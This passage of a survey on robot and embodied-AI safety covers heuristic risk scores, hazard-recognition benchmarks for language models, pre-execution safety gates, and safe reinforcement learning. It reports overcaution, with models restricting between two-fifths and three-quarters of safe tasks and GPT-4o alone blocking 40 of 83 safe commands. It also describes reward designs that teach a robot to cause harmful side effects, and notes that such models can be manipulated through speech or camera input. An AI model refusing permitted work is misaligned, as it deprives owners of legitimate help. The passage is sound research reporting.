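Other researchers have since used measurements of real people. In Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, the robot is a factory arm that hands objects to a worker. The method calculates three scores between 0 and 1. The distance score $r_D$ rises as the person gets closer, the velocity score $r_V$ rises with the arm's speed towards the person, and the attention score $r_H$ rises as the person's head turns away. The total is

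$$\frac{r_D+r_V+2r_H}{4}.$$

Katranis and colleagues compared two recorded handovers, one of them dangerous, in which the arm movements were the same. The velocity scores were almost identical, with a maximum of about 0.55. The distance score stayed high for much longer in the dangerous handover because the worker stood too close. The scores therefore help an engineer find out why a handover is dangerous.

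However, averaging is a poor way to decide when to stop the arm. If the arm moves at full speed towards a worker who is already too close but is watching it, the total is (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the worker is looking away, but the distance and velocity scores are only 0.2 and 0.3, the total is higher, at 0.625, even though the situation is safer. Ertle's method of adding risks avoids this, because a further danger can only raise the total.

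### Hazard knowledge in language models

Writing rules by hand takes time, and language models have already processed a great deal of text about kitchens, injuries and household products. Vision-language models can also process images. Robot makers increasingly use such models to interpret instructions and plan tasks, so researchers have begun to test how well the models identify physical dangers.

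Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is a large early test of this kind. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025) built some of its scenarios from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition to each photograph, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene. Other scenarios came from hospital injury reports. The model being tested had to judge whether each instruction was undesirable, such as an instruction to leave a freshly mopped school hallway without warning signs.

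The test set contains 2,273 instructions in 310 contexts, with 1,140 human labels. The best result, 84.3% agreement with people, relied on a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that the model receives before the question. Sermanet and colleagues generated the lists automatically from the data. Automatically revising one list raised its agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on the first robot models in this family, also measures agreement with human judgements of safety. A high score means that a model's judgements of instructions match people's. The model could still miss a hazard that the human judges also missed, and some disagreements are about taste rather than injury, because "undesirable" covers both.

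*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the questions, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos of five to ten seconds and 164 images. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, and then judge what would happen if the robot told the grandmother.

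| Task in ASIMOV-2.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| Recognize whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | Violations in 38.6% of cases for the best model, 75% for the worst |

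The three large models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, were good at naming a danger but clearly worse at judging what to do about it. In the pointing task, a model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kg and then have to pick out suitable objects in a picture. The most common mistakes concerned the shape and type of the gripper. Such facts about a particular machine are rarer in ordinary text than the fact that pills can poison children.

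The models also did worse with videos than with text. Jindal and colleagues report an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5, and a smaller one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some videos, the model had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, enough time for a walking person to cover 1.2 m. Smaller models, which a robot could run on board without a delay, generally scored lower.

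Google's own models generated the scenarios, images and videos, which may have favoured Gemini, but the effect is probably limited because human raters set the correct answers. In one of the paper's more encouraging results, a Google robot model had the lowest violation rate in the pointing task after training on only 200 further examples. But those examples were made in the same way as the test, and real pictures from a robot's camera might be harder.

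### From naming a hazard to avoiding it

A robot that can name a hazard still has to choose a suitable response and carry it out. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of response separately from knowledge of the hazard. The benchmark has 1,632 tasks, of which 1,092 show a single image and 540 show a sequence of images from a task in progress. The model being tested can proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with safeguards. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person.

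The scoring has three stages. The model must choose the right type of response, then explain the hazard correctly, and then describe a workable next action with any necessary questions or safeguards. A response counts as complete only if it passes all three. The table gives results for the single images, in percent.

| Model | Right response | And right hazard | And workable action | Safe tasks it restricted | Needed interventions it omitted |
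|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6 | 67.7 | 55.8 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.6 | 68.8 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8 | 58.2 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 37.3 | 1.9 | 64.7 |

When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response, it also passed the hazard stage 96% of the time, but only 81% of the responses that passed both stages described a workable action. GPT-6 Astra had a similar weakness in sequences that called for safeguards. When it chose the right response and identified the hazard in those sequences, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 also had the best complete score on the sequences, 61.5%.

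The large models were also overcautious. They restricted between two-fifths and three-quarters of the safe tasks shown in single images, by refusing, asking a needless question or adding needless safeguards. An owner would soon tire of such a robot and might try to switch the checks off. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, restricted almost no safe tasks, but mainly because it went ahead with nearly everything, including 64.7% of the cases that needed an intervention.

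Models have improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in ASIMOV-2.0 a year earlier, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash beats it here by more than ten points while restricting far fewer safe tasks. Safety training has had more mixed results. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 40,000 examples, which raised its complete score on the sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. The trained model accepted no harmful requests in the sequences, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 47.4%.

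The scoring is lenient in one respect, since a response passes the safeguard check if it covers at least half of the listed safeguards. The models only describe what the robot should do next, without any robot carrying it out, and GPT-5 judges the descriptions. On a sample of single-image responses, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 93.7% of the time.

Other benchmarks put the robot in a simulated home but differ in where the danger comes from. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), early ones such as SafeAgentBench mainly test whether a robot refuses a hazardous instruction. In IS-Bench, the instructions are harmless and the risks emerge during the task, so the robot has to deal with them and still finish. In a task of this kind, such as taking the dishes to the sink, a filter that checks only the instruction would miss the risks,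 and a monitor that stops the robot at the first sign of danger would keep it from finishing.

Robots can also move unsafely while carrying out a task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which tests vision-language-action models by checking recorded simulations against safety rules. These models turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Some succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks but were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. For instance, a robot may put a coffee pot on the burner as asked but knock into something else on the way.

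Most of these violations would not injure anybody, so the percentages are not accident rates. But a benchmark that records only whether the pot reached the burner will miss many violations, and telling the robot to be careful may not prevent them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another experiment in which robots instructed to avoid obstacles still displaced them in most runs. It also mentions tests in which a leading general-purpose model controlled a real arm directly. The researchers halted those tests after unsafe movements damaged the hardware.

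Google DeepMind's more recent tests have also moved from questions towards decisions during a task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark in July 2026. It tests a system in which one model plans and another controls the robot's movements, and measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) claims significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby.

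These models can also stop the robot when somebody comes too close, but Google DeepMind cautions on its web page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The laser scanner in a factory cell has to meet a validated worst-case reaction time, and no benchmark score can replace that. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) therefore treats the model's judgement as one layer of protection, alongside separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions.

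### SafeGate's check before execution

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which combines a language model with fixed rules to check a command before the robot begins to plan. The language model looks for four types of hazard: physical, psychological, operational, and harmful consequences after the task is over. It checks for each type at three levels. At the task level, it considers only the command. It then adds the surroundings, and finally what it knows about the user.

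If a robot is told to bring hot coffee to somebody's daughter, the coffee is a physical hazard at the task level. At the next level, a toy on the floor might make the hazard worse. At the user level, the daughter could be a child or an adult, and SafeGate instructs the model to report her age as unknown instead of assuming that she is an adult.

A conventional program then makes the decision. It matches each hazard to a template, written by people in advance, that sets conditions for preventing the harm. If a serious hazard cannot be prevented, the program rejects the command. If important information is missing, it defers and asks the user a question, and it also defers if no template fits the hazard. Otherwise it authorizes the task, and the conditions from the templates become a contract that the robot must keep. The program checks the plan against this contract and halts the robot if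 the robot breaks a condition during the task.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decision stage on a benchmark of 230 commands, of which 83 were safe, 100 were unsafe and most of the rest were ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models on their own and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

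| System | Safe commands blocked, of 83 | Unsafe commands authorized, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 73 | 0 |
| SELP | 12 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 21 | 39 |

GPT-4o stopped every unsafe command both on its own and with the twelve cells and fixed decision rules, but with them it blocked 34 fewer safe commands. Much of a model's overcaution may therefore come from how developers use it. By the 3/n rule, a system with no failures in 100 commands could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%, and this bound applies only to commands like those in the benchmark.

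SafeGate did worse with the ambiguous commands, for which the correct response was to ask. It deferred on only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. A robot that doesn't ask may guess wrong, for example about what a bottle contains. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate could settle some of these cases by structured reasoning, but they also say that its deferrals need further work.

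A second test used 30 simulated household scenarios, all of them hazardous. SafeGate blocked all 30, but a system that refused everything would have done the same. RoboGuard authorized 28, and SELP authorized all ten scenarios in which important information was missing. The tests on a real robot produced only qualitative findings.

Under the contract, SafeGate rejects every further action once it has halted the robot. This is sensible if the robot is about to cut somebody, but less so if it is holding a leaking bottle above a socket. Ertle's planner is meant to avoid this drawback. Ertle's robot with the gun had no good options, but it could still move to a less dangerous place.

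### Hand-written rules and learned judgement

Even a short list of hand-written rules can have an obvious gap. Ertle's object list marks the cleaning solvent as toxic, but none of his six rules mentions toxicity, so his robot was free to carry the solvent right past the person. A language model would probably notice this, since warnings about solvents are common. Broad knowledge is the models' main advantage, and the 92.3% score for naming injuries in ASIMOV-2.0 shows that they have this advantage in practice.

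This advantage shrinks in specialized workplaces. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots and other physical AI systems, concludes that general common sense is not enough there and that developers have to add knowledge of the field. A hospital, for example, has rules about which objects must stay sterile, and a robot cannot tell from an object's appearance whether someone has touched it.

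Rules are easier to predict than learned judgement. Given the same objects and distances, Ertle's rules always give the same risk, so an owner can learn how the robot behaves. A rule can still be predictably wrong, like the one that assumes every cooking plate is hot. With learned judgement, small changes in how developers set up the question can greatly change the answer. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning before the answer generally reduced violations, but that GPT models did not improve steadily from medium to high reasoning effort. People can also deliberately manipulate robots that rely on such models through what they say to the robot or place in front of its cameras.

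The approaches differ most in how easily somebody can check the system. An engineer can read Ertle's six rules in a few minutes, work out how far the robot will stay from a hot plate, and notice that none of them covers toxicity. Nobody can read a neural network in this way. The constitutions of Sermanet and colleagues are readable, but what each sentence means in a given kitchen still depends on the model, so a checker also has to test how the model applies them.

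A maker could therefore use a language model to suggest hazards and fixed rules to set the limits, much as SafeGate does. This makes the decision easy to check once the hazards are listed. But it doesn't help if the model misses a hazard, because SafeGate authorizes any command unless a rule gives a reason to stop it. If the model finds a hazard that no template covers, SafeGate asks the user to create a template, which a safety engineer could do but most household users could not.

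Replacing the language model also calls for new tests, because the gate may then authorize a command it used to reject, even though its rules have not changed.

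## Experiments on the dangers that learning itself creates

Most experiments on hazard recognition test a robot or model that has finished learning, but learning itself can also create hazards. Amodei, Olah and colleagues described several of these in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Their main example is an imaginary cleaning robot. While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. If its reward depends only on cleaning fast, it might knock over a vase in its way. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

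The mop is an example of harmful trial and error, and the vase is an example of a reward that omits side effects. The factory floor is an example of distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of training. Retraining or further learning can also make a robot worse at something it used to do safely. Researchers have studied all four mechanisms in experiments, mostly in simulation.

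Ertle asks whether a robot learns during development or after delivery, from experts or from unqualified users, and in a simulation, a laboratory or its real workplace. The answers determine who could get hurt when the robot makes a mistake.

### Harmful trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer actions that lead to a higher total reward. To discover better strategies, it has to try unfamiliar actions, some of which may be dangerous.

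Ertle studied the dangers that learning itself creates in a simulated "cliff walk", a standard exercise from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal on the far side of a barrier of hazardous fields. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 points for entering a hazardous field, which also ends the attempt.

Ertle lengthened the barrier twice, from 1 field to 10 and then to 20, so the shortest safe route grew from 4 steps to 22 and then 42. The robot could discover each change only by running into the barrier. It had 500 attempts in the first phase, 1,500 in the second and 3,000 in the third. The experiment imitates a robot that learns during use, without a human teacher, in a place where the danger has moved.

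Ertle compared two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, Q-learning updates the estimate as follows:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how much one experience changes the estimate, and $\gamma$ how much later rewards count. Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the robot actually takes next, instead of the best one:

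$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

For example, suppose the robot steps onto a field beside the barrier, where the best action is worth −3, but then tries one worth −500. With $\gamma=1$, Q-learning moves its estimate for the step towards −4 and Sarsa towards −501. With Sarsa, the robot therefore learns to stay away from the barrier because its own experiments there are risky. In Ertle's results, however, the two rules performed about equally well overall.

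The strategy for deciding when to experiment mattered more, and so did its settings. Ertle tested five strategies:

- ε-greedy takes a random action with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise the action with the best estimate.
- Softmax chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates.
- VDBE experiments more in places where recent rewards differed from the estimates.
- VDBE-Softmax combines VDBE with Softmax.
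- Reinforce VDBE-Softmax also adjusts its own setting.

A long barrier is harder to avoid than a short one, so Ertle scored each attempt relative to chance. If the attempt lasted $n$ steps, the score is

$$\frac{F}{P(n)},$$

where $F$ is 1 if the robot entered a hazardous field and 0 if it did not, and $P(n)$ is the probability that a robot moving at random would have entered one within $n$ steps. In the third phase, a random robot has only about 7 chances in a trillion of reaching the goal within the limit of 200 steps.

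Ertle takes a score of about 1 to mean that the robot does no better than chance, but the formula can give a random robot an average score above 1. If a random robot has a 25% chance of falling on its first step and another 25% on its second, its average score is 0.25/0.25 + 0.25/0.5 = 1.5. A learning robot that scores 1 is therefore doing better than chance.

| Settings | Barrier of 1 field | Barrier of 10 fields | Barrier of 20 fields |
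|---|---|---|---|
| Best, either rule | Most strategies soon avoid the hazard | Most soon avoid it again | Most soon avoid it again; Reinforce VDBE-Softmax takes much longer |
| Worst, Q-learning | ε-greedy and Softmax never stop experimenting | VDBE doesn't stop either; VDBE-Softmax seems to settle | Reinforce VDBE-Softmax settles within 2,000 attempts; ε-greedy, Softmax and VDBE do not |
| Worst, Sarsa | ε-greedy and Softmax never stop experimenting | Only Reinforce VDBE-Softmax settles; VDBE starts to unlearn after 200 attempts | Little change; ε-greedy and VDBE-Softmax improve slightly |

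ε-greedy worked best at ε = 0, with no deliberate random actions, and worst at ε = 0.5, where the robot moved at random half the time. According to *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications* (Tokic and colleagues, 2012), VDBE-Softmax already had an advantage over ε-greedy and Softmax in an earlier version of the experiment because its results depended less on a well-chosen setting.

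Every combination entered hazardous fields several times before it learned a safe route. Ertle therefore warns against using these methods in safety-critical applications without addressing this problem. Because many combinations did much better than chance, he also suggests that a robot whose built-in safety measures have failed might do better by learning than by acting at random. Pressing its emergency button could count as a large negative reward. But this would help only with hazards that the robot can survive several times, and in a kitchen the equivalent of a 500-point penalty might be a fire.

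### Trial and error on physical robots

A robot can also damage itself by experimenting. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* compared exploration methods for Leo, a two-legged walking robot. One type of random noise produced the highest total reward but also the most falls. Another method drastically reduced wear on the gearboxes, but the robot still fell often.

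A robot can limit the harm with a backup policy, a prepared way of returning to safety. Hans and colleagues combined this with a function that estimates beforehand whether an action is safe. Ertle objects that they assume the robot always passes through a hazardous situation before an accident, which leaves time for the backup. Some actions lead directly from a safe situation to an accident. For example, once the robot has let go of a glass bowl above a tiled floor, a backup policy cannot stop the bowl from falling.

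A person can also act as the backup by taking over or pressing stop, but this takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues point out that real-world attempts often need somebody to supervise them and reset the scene, and that withholding help to save money can make learning less safe. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that the feedback methods that made language models safer are harder to apply to robots because rewards from physical attempts are expensive to collect and unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

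Human intervention also makes the accident count misleading. Suppose a robot in training would cause an accident in 1 of 100 tasks, and its supervisor prevents 19 out of 20 of these accidents. In 2,000 tasks, the maker would expect one accident with the supervisor and 20 without. The maker therefore has to count interventions as well as accidents before it lets the robot work alone.

Ertle accepts learning in simulation, and in laboratories where qualified people supervise it. He considers learning from unqualified users risky because they may not foresee the consequences of what they teach, and because nobody knows their intentions.

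### A reward that omits side effects

Even if nothing goes wrong during training, the robot may learn to do something harmful because its reward doesn't count the harm. Suppose a cleaning robot receives 10 points for finishing and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 5 steps and knocks over a vase, while the detour takes 8. The robot scores 5 on the direct route and 2 on the detour, so it learns to knock over the vase. A penalty of more than 3 points for knocking over the vase would make the detour score higher, but the designer has to think of the vase and the robot has to detect that the vase has fallen.

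In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested the effect of training vision-language-action models for the task alone in five simulated settings, including a wheeled robot in a cluttered room and an arm that has to reach past an upright cylinder. The models learned before use, from rewards that engineers had programmed. In all five settings, the model trained only for the task had a higher safety cost, mainly from collisions and other violations, than any model with safety measures.

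### Constrained reinforcement learning

A common remedy is to separate the costs of unsafe behaviour from the reward and set a limit on them. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ (the robot's way of choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the safety cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The robot should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below $d$. In practice, training usually maximizes $r_t-\lambda c_t$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This adjustment sets the penalty for breaking a vase, so the designer doesn't have to guess it, but the designer still has to include broken vases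 in the cost.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, it permits individual accidents. Suppose $d=0.1$ and scalding somebody has a cost of 10. A robot that scalds somebody in one of every 100 tasks and has no other costs averages 0.1, so it meets the limit. If it does ten tasks a day, it scalds somebody every ten days on average. A robot that never hurts anybody but lightly bumps a chair in every task, at a cost of 0.2, exceeds the limit.

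The designer could give scalding a cost of 1,000, which would lower the permitted rate to one in 10,000 tasks. But training would then have to estimate how often a very rare event happens, and a robot that practises for 5,000 tasks may never encounter it.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model. They deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour in training so that the model would meet dangers that ordinary practice might miss. The project page lists the dangers in the simulated homes as corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, critical points and dangerous equipment. Compared with FLaRe, the best earlier method, SafeVLA reduced the cumulative cost of violations by 83.58% and raised task success by 3.85%. The reduction in violations is large, but it is an average, so individual runs could still include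 serious ones.

Simulation keeps the provoked accidents harmless. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the model inside a "world model", a neural network that predicts the video a robot's camera would record after each action. The system estimates progress from the predicted images and collision risk from the network's internal representation of the scene. The robot can practise without a physical scene, but a hazard that the world model fails to predict does not raise the estimated risk.

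### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every command between the learned controller and the motors, and changes it only if it would break a rule. One way to write the rule is with a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter chooses the command $u$ closest to the learned controller's command $u_L$ that satisfies the rule:

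$$\min_u\ \|u-u_L\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

The rule limits how fast the safety margin $h$ may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may let it shrink, and when it reaches zero, the robot may not let it shrink any further.

For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person standing still. At distance $D$ the margin is $h=D-0.5$, and it shrinks at the robot's approach speed $v$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the rule becomes

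$$v\le D-0.5.$$

The robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s from 1 m away. The limit falls linearly as the robot gets closer, as it does between the two scanner fields of a factory cell. If the learned controller outputs 0.8 m/s at 1 m, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s.

Unlike a limit on average cost, this rule applies to every command in every run, but it works only if the robot measures the distance correctly, can carry out the corrected command and has a permitted command available. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the rule at 1 m requires $v\le-1.1$, so the robot has to back away at at least 1.1 m/s. If a wall is behind the robot, no command satisfies the rule, and the maker has to decide what the robot does instead.

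The filter also guards only against dangers that somebody has expressed mathematically. Suppose the robot in the example puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove while the person is 3 m away. The margin $h$ is 2.5 m, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. An engineer could add a second barrier function for the distance between the bowl and the stove, but the robot would then have to recognize that the bowl is plastic and the stove may be hot. Sinha and colleagues credit barrier functions and similar methods with strong assurances for physical safety, but find that they often fall short for semantic safety.

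Filters have the practical advantage that developers can add them to an existing model. *VLSA* (2025) proposes adding a safety layer of this general type to vision-language-action models without retraining them. It criticizes methods like SafeVLA for requiring a lot of computing power and for allowing training to trade safety for task performance.

### Comparing the two remedies

Tayal and Nambi compared SafeVLA's training with a filter based on barrier functions, in simulation. They also tested their own method, ShieldVLA, which trains a second neural network to estimate the worst safety margin that lies ahead:

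$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is negative during a violation. If $V(s)$ is negative, no policy can avoid a violation from state $s$. During training, the robot learns only from the task reward when the network rates its action as safe, and only from the safety estimate otherwise. The estimate depends on the worst moment of a run, so safe moments cannot offset a collision.

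The table gives the percentage of 200 runs in which the robot reached its goal without any violation, followed by the average safety cost per run.

| Simulated setting | Task-only training | SafeVLA | Barrier-function filter | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 8%; 45.7 | 22%; 2.66 | 18%; 1.31 | 32%; 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 30%; 22.2 | 34%; 14.6 | 38%; 12.1 | 54%; 6.90 |
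| Home robot moving to a place | 45%; 13.2 | 59%; 1.82 | 24%; 1.22 | 68%; 1.44 |
| Home robot fetching an object | 15%; 14.1 | 34%; 8.98 | 18%; 6.34 | 49%; 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10%; 45.0 | 34%; 13.4 | 29%; 6.80 | 45%; 3.50 |

The filter had lower costs than SafeVLA in all five settings, but fewer fully successful runs in four of them. For the home robot moving to a place, the filter had the lowest cost of all but a success rate of only 24%. A robot that hardly moves would also have a low cost, so reporting both numbers is important.

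The benefit of constrained training also depended on the task. SafeVLA reduced the cost by 86% when the home robot only had to move, but by 36% when it also had to fetch an object. Even ShieldVLA either missed the goal or committed a violation in 32% to 68% of runs. Tayal and Nambi claim that ShieldVLA reduced the cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA, but the five reductions in the table average about 47%.

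ShieldVLA's safety margins come from a vision-language model that answers prepared questions about camera images. For the wheeled robot, all five questions concern obstacles, such as how close the nearest one is and whether the robot is touching it. The method has the same gap as the filter if nobody writes a question about plastic and heat. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that the robot has to come close to danger often enough in training, which is difficult when unsafe events are very rare.

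### Distribution shift

All these methods use training data, and a home is likely to look different from that data. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well ten vision-language-action models cope with such differences in simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers changed one type of condition at a time and kept the trained models' parameters fixed during the test. The table gives the task success rates of three of the models, in percent.

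| Change | OpenVLA | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Starting position of the arm | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Noise in the images | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 |

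A robot's success rate can fall from 97% to 37% just because its arm starts in a different position. Some newer models handle changes in appearance better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its model's success rate fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points in the same tests when the lighting, background or image noise changed. But it fell to 67.3% when the object layout changed and to 9.8% when the camera position changed.

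A robot can fail a task without causing harm, as when its arm misses a cup and touches nothing, so the type of mistake is more informative than the failure itself. Several models did nearly as well when the researchers added distracting objects, but much worse when they moved the target. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorized where the target usually was. A kitchen robot with this habit might reach for the place where a mug used to be when somebody's hand is there.

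Some models also largely ignored their instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks without any instruction as with one. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped almost to zero, and the models still tended to reach for the soup. The same mistake could hurt somebody if a robot brought them the wrong bottle of medicine.

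Good results with reworded instructions can thus mean either that a model understands many wordings or that it ignores instructions altogether. Other models are sensitive to wording. In an example from *RobustVLA* (2025), a baseline model correctly followed "put the cup next to the plate" but not "gently place the cup by the side of the dish". *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) tests paraphrases separately from instructions for another task, random words and no instruction. A model that succeeds with paraphrases but also does its usual task when given random words is probably ignoring its instructions.

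Safety can also get worse while success hardly changes. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours of obstacles or scenery in their simulations, the home robot trained with SafeVLA reached its destination without a violation in 54% of runs, down from 59%, but its average safety cost rose by 88%, from 1.82 to 3.42. For the wheeled robot, success fell from 34% to 29% and safety cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6. SafeVLA's developers claim that its safety behaviour carries over to unfamiliar conditions, but these results suggest that this depends on the robot and on what changes.

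ShieldVLA had lower safety costs than SafeVLA under every change that Tayal and Nambi tested. When they changed colours and lighting together, ShieldVLA's cost fell in the home robot's navigation task but rose in the other two settings. They attribute its robustness to the safety network, which they say becomes more cautious with unfamiliar images and steers the robot back to safety. The improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear because, by their description of the method, the network guides the robot only during training.

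### When further learning makes a robot worse

A maker could respond to such failures by training the robot on more situations. Gao and colleagues note that the robot may not keep its earlier abilities after this training, and that a newly trained model needs validation before release. In a small example from Ertle's cliff walk, Sarsa with badly set VDBE seemed to be learning to avoid the longer barrier but then got worse again.

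Ertle's experiments on learning safety rules from demonstration are another example. A person shows the robot which situations are risky, so the robot does not have to discover them through accidents. But the demonstrator has to come close enough to the hazard to show where it begins, without causing an accident. Ertle did these demonstrations in a laboratory, before any robot used the rules.

In the ironing task, the hazard was an iron left too long in one place on the board. In the stacking task, it was a narrow object placed upright on another, because it could fall off. A head-mounted camera recorded the objects' positions using markers printed on them. At each moment, the program received 14 numbers giving the position, angles and speed of each object relative to the other. The demonstrator pressed a key while the situation was risky.

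Ertle trained a decision tree and two types of neural network on one, two and then three demonstrations of about two minutes each. He tested them on a fourth demonstration, which contained 200 risky moments for ironing and 106 for stacking. Finally, he added the test demonstration to the training data and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of risky moments that each program recognized.

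| Training data | Ironing: decision tree | Ironing: RBF network | Ironing: perceptron | Stacking: decision tree | Stacking: RBF network | Stacking: perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 88 | 74 | 80 | 64 | 47 | 19 |
| 2 demonstrations | 86 | 84 | 78 | 75 | 45 | 76 |
| 3 demonstrations | 85 | 88 | 79 | 61 | 44 | 62 |
| 3 and the test itself | 90 | 74 | 74 | 63 | 45 | 53 |

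After the third stacking demonstration, the decision tree missed about 41 of the 106 risky moments, up from about 27 before it. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, also fell from 0.75 to 0.66, so any reduction in false alarms did not make up for the extra misses. Even after training on the test demonstration, the tree detected only 63% of that demonstration's risky moments.

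The exact figures are not very reliable. Successive moments in a video are nearly identical, so 106 of them are much weaker evidence than 106 separate situations. Also, if the demonstrator pressed the key slightly late, correct warnings would count as mistakes. But the decline is large enough to show why a maker should repeat earlier safety tests after adding training data, even if the new data concern the same task.

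Ertle recommends that safety engineers check and correct every learned rule before a robot uses it. For severe hazards, he would allow this type of learning only during development. After delivery, he would consider it only for tasks where mistakes have minor consequences. He prefers the decision tree partly because engineers can read it. For example, an engineer can see that the ironing tree uses speed, position and angle but not temperature, so it gives the same warning when the iron is unplugged.

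## Accident records and reported incidents

Experiments can show how learning makes a robot dangerous, but not how often robots hurt people in use. Estimating that rate requires both accident records and the time the robots spent running. Accident records for factory robots go back decades but rarely include running time. Robotaxis, which carry passengers on public streets without a driver, have crash reports and, from one company, mileage. The records for humanoids are mainly videos and news stories.

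### Deaths and injuries from factory robots

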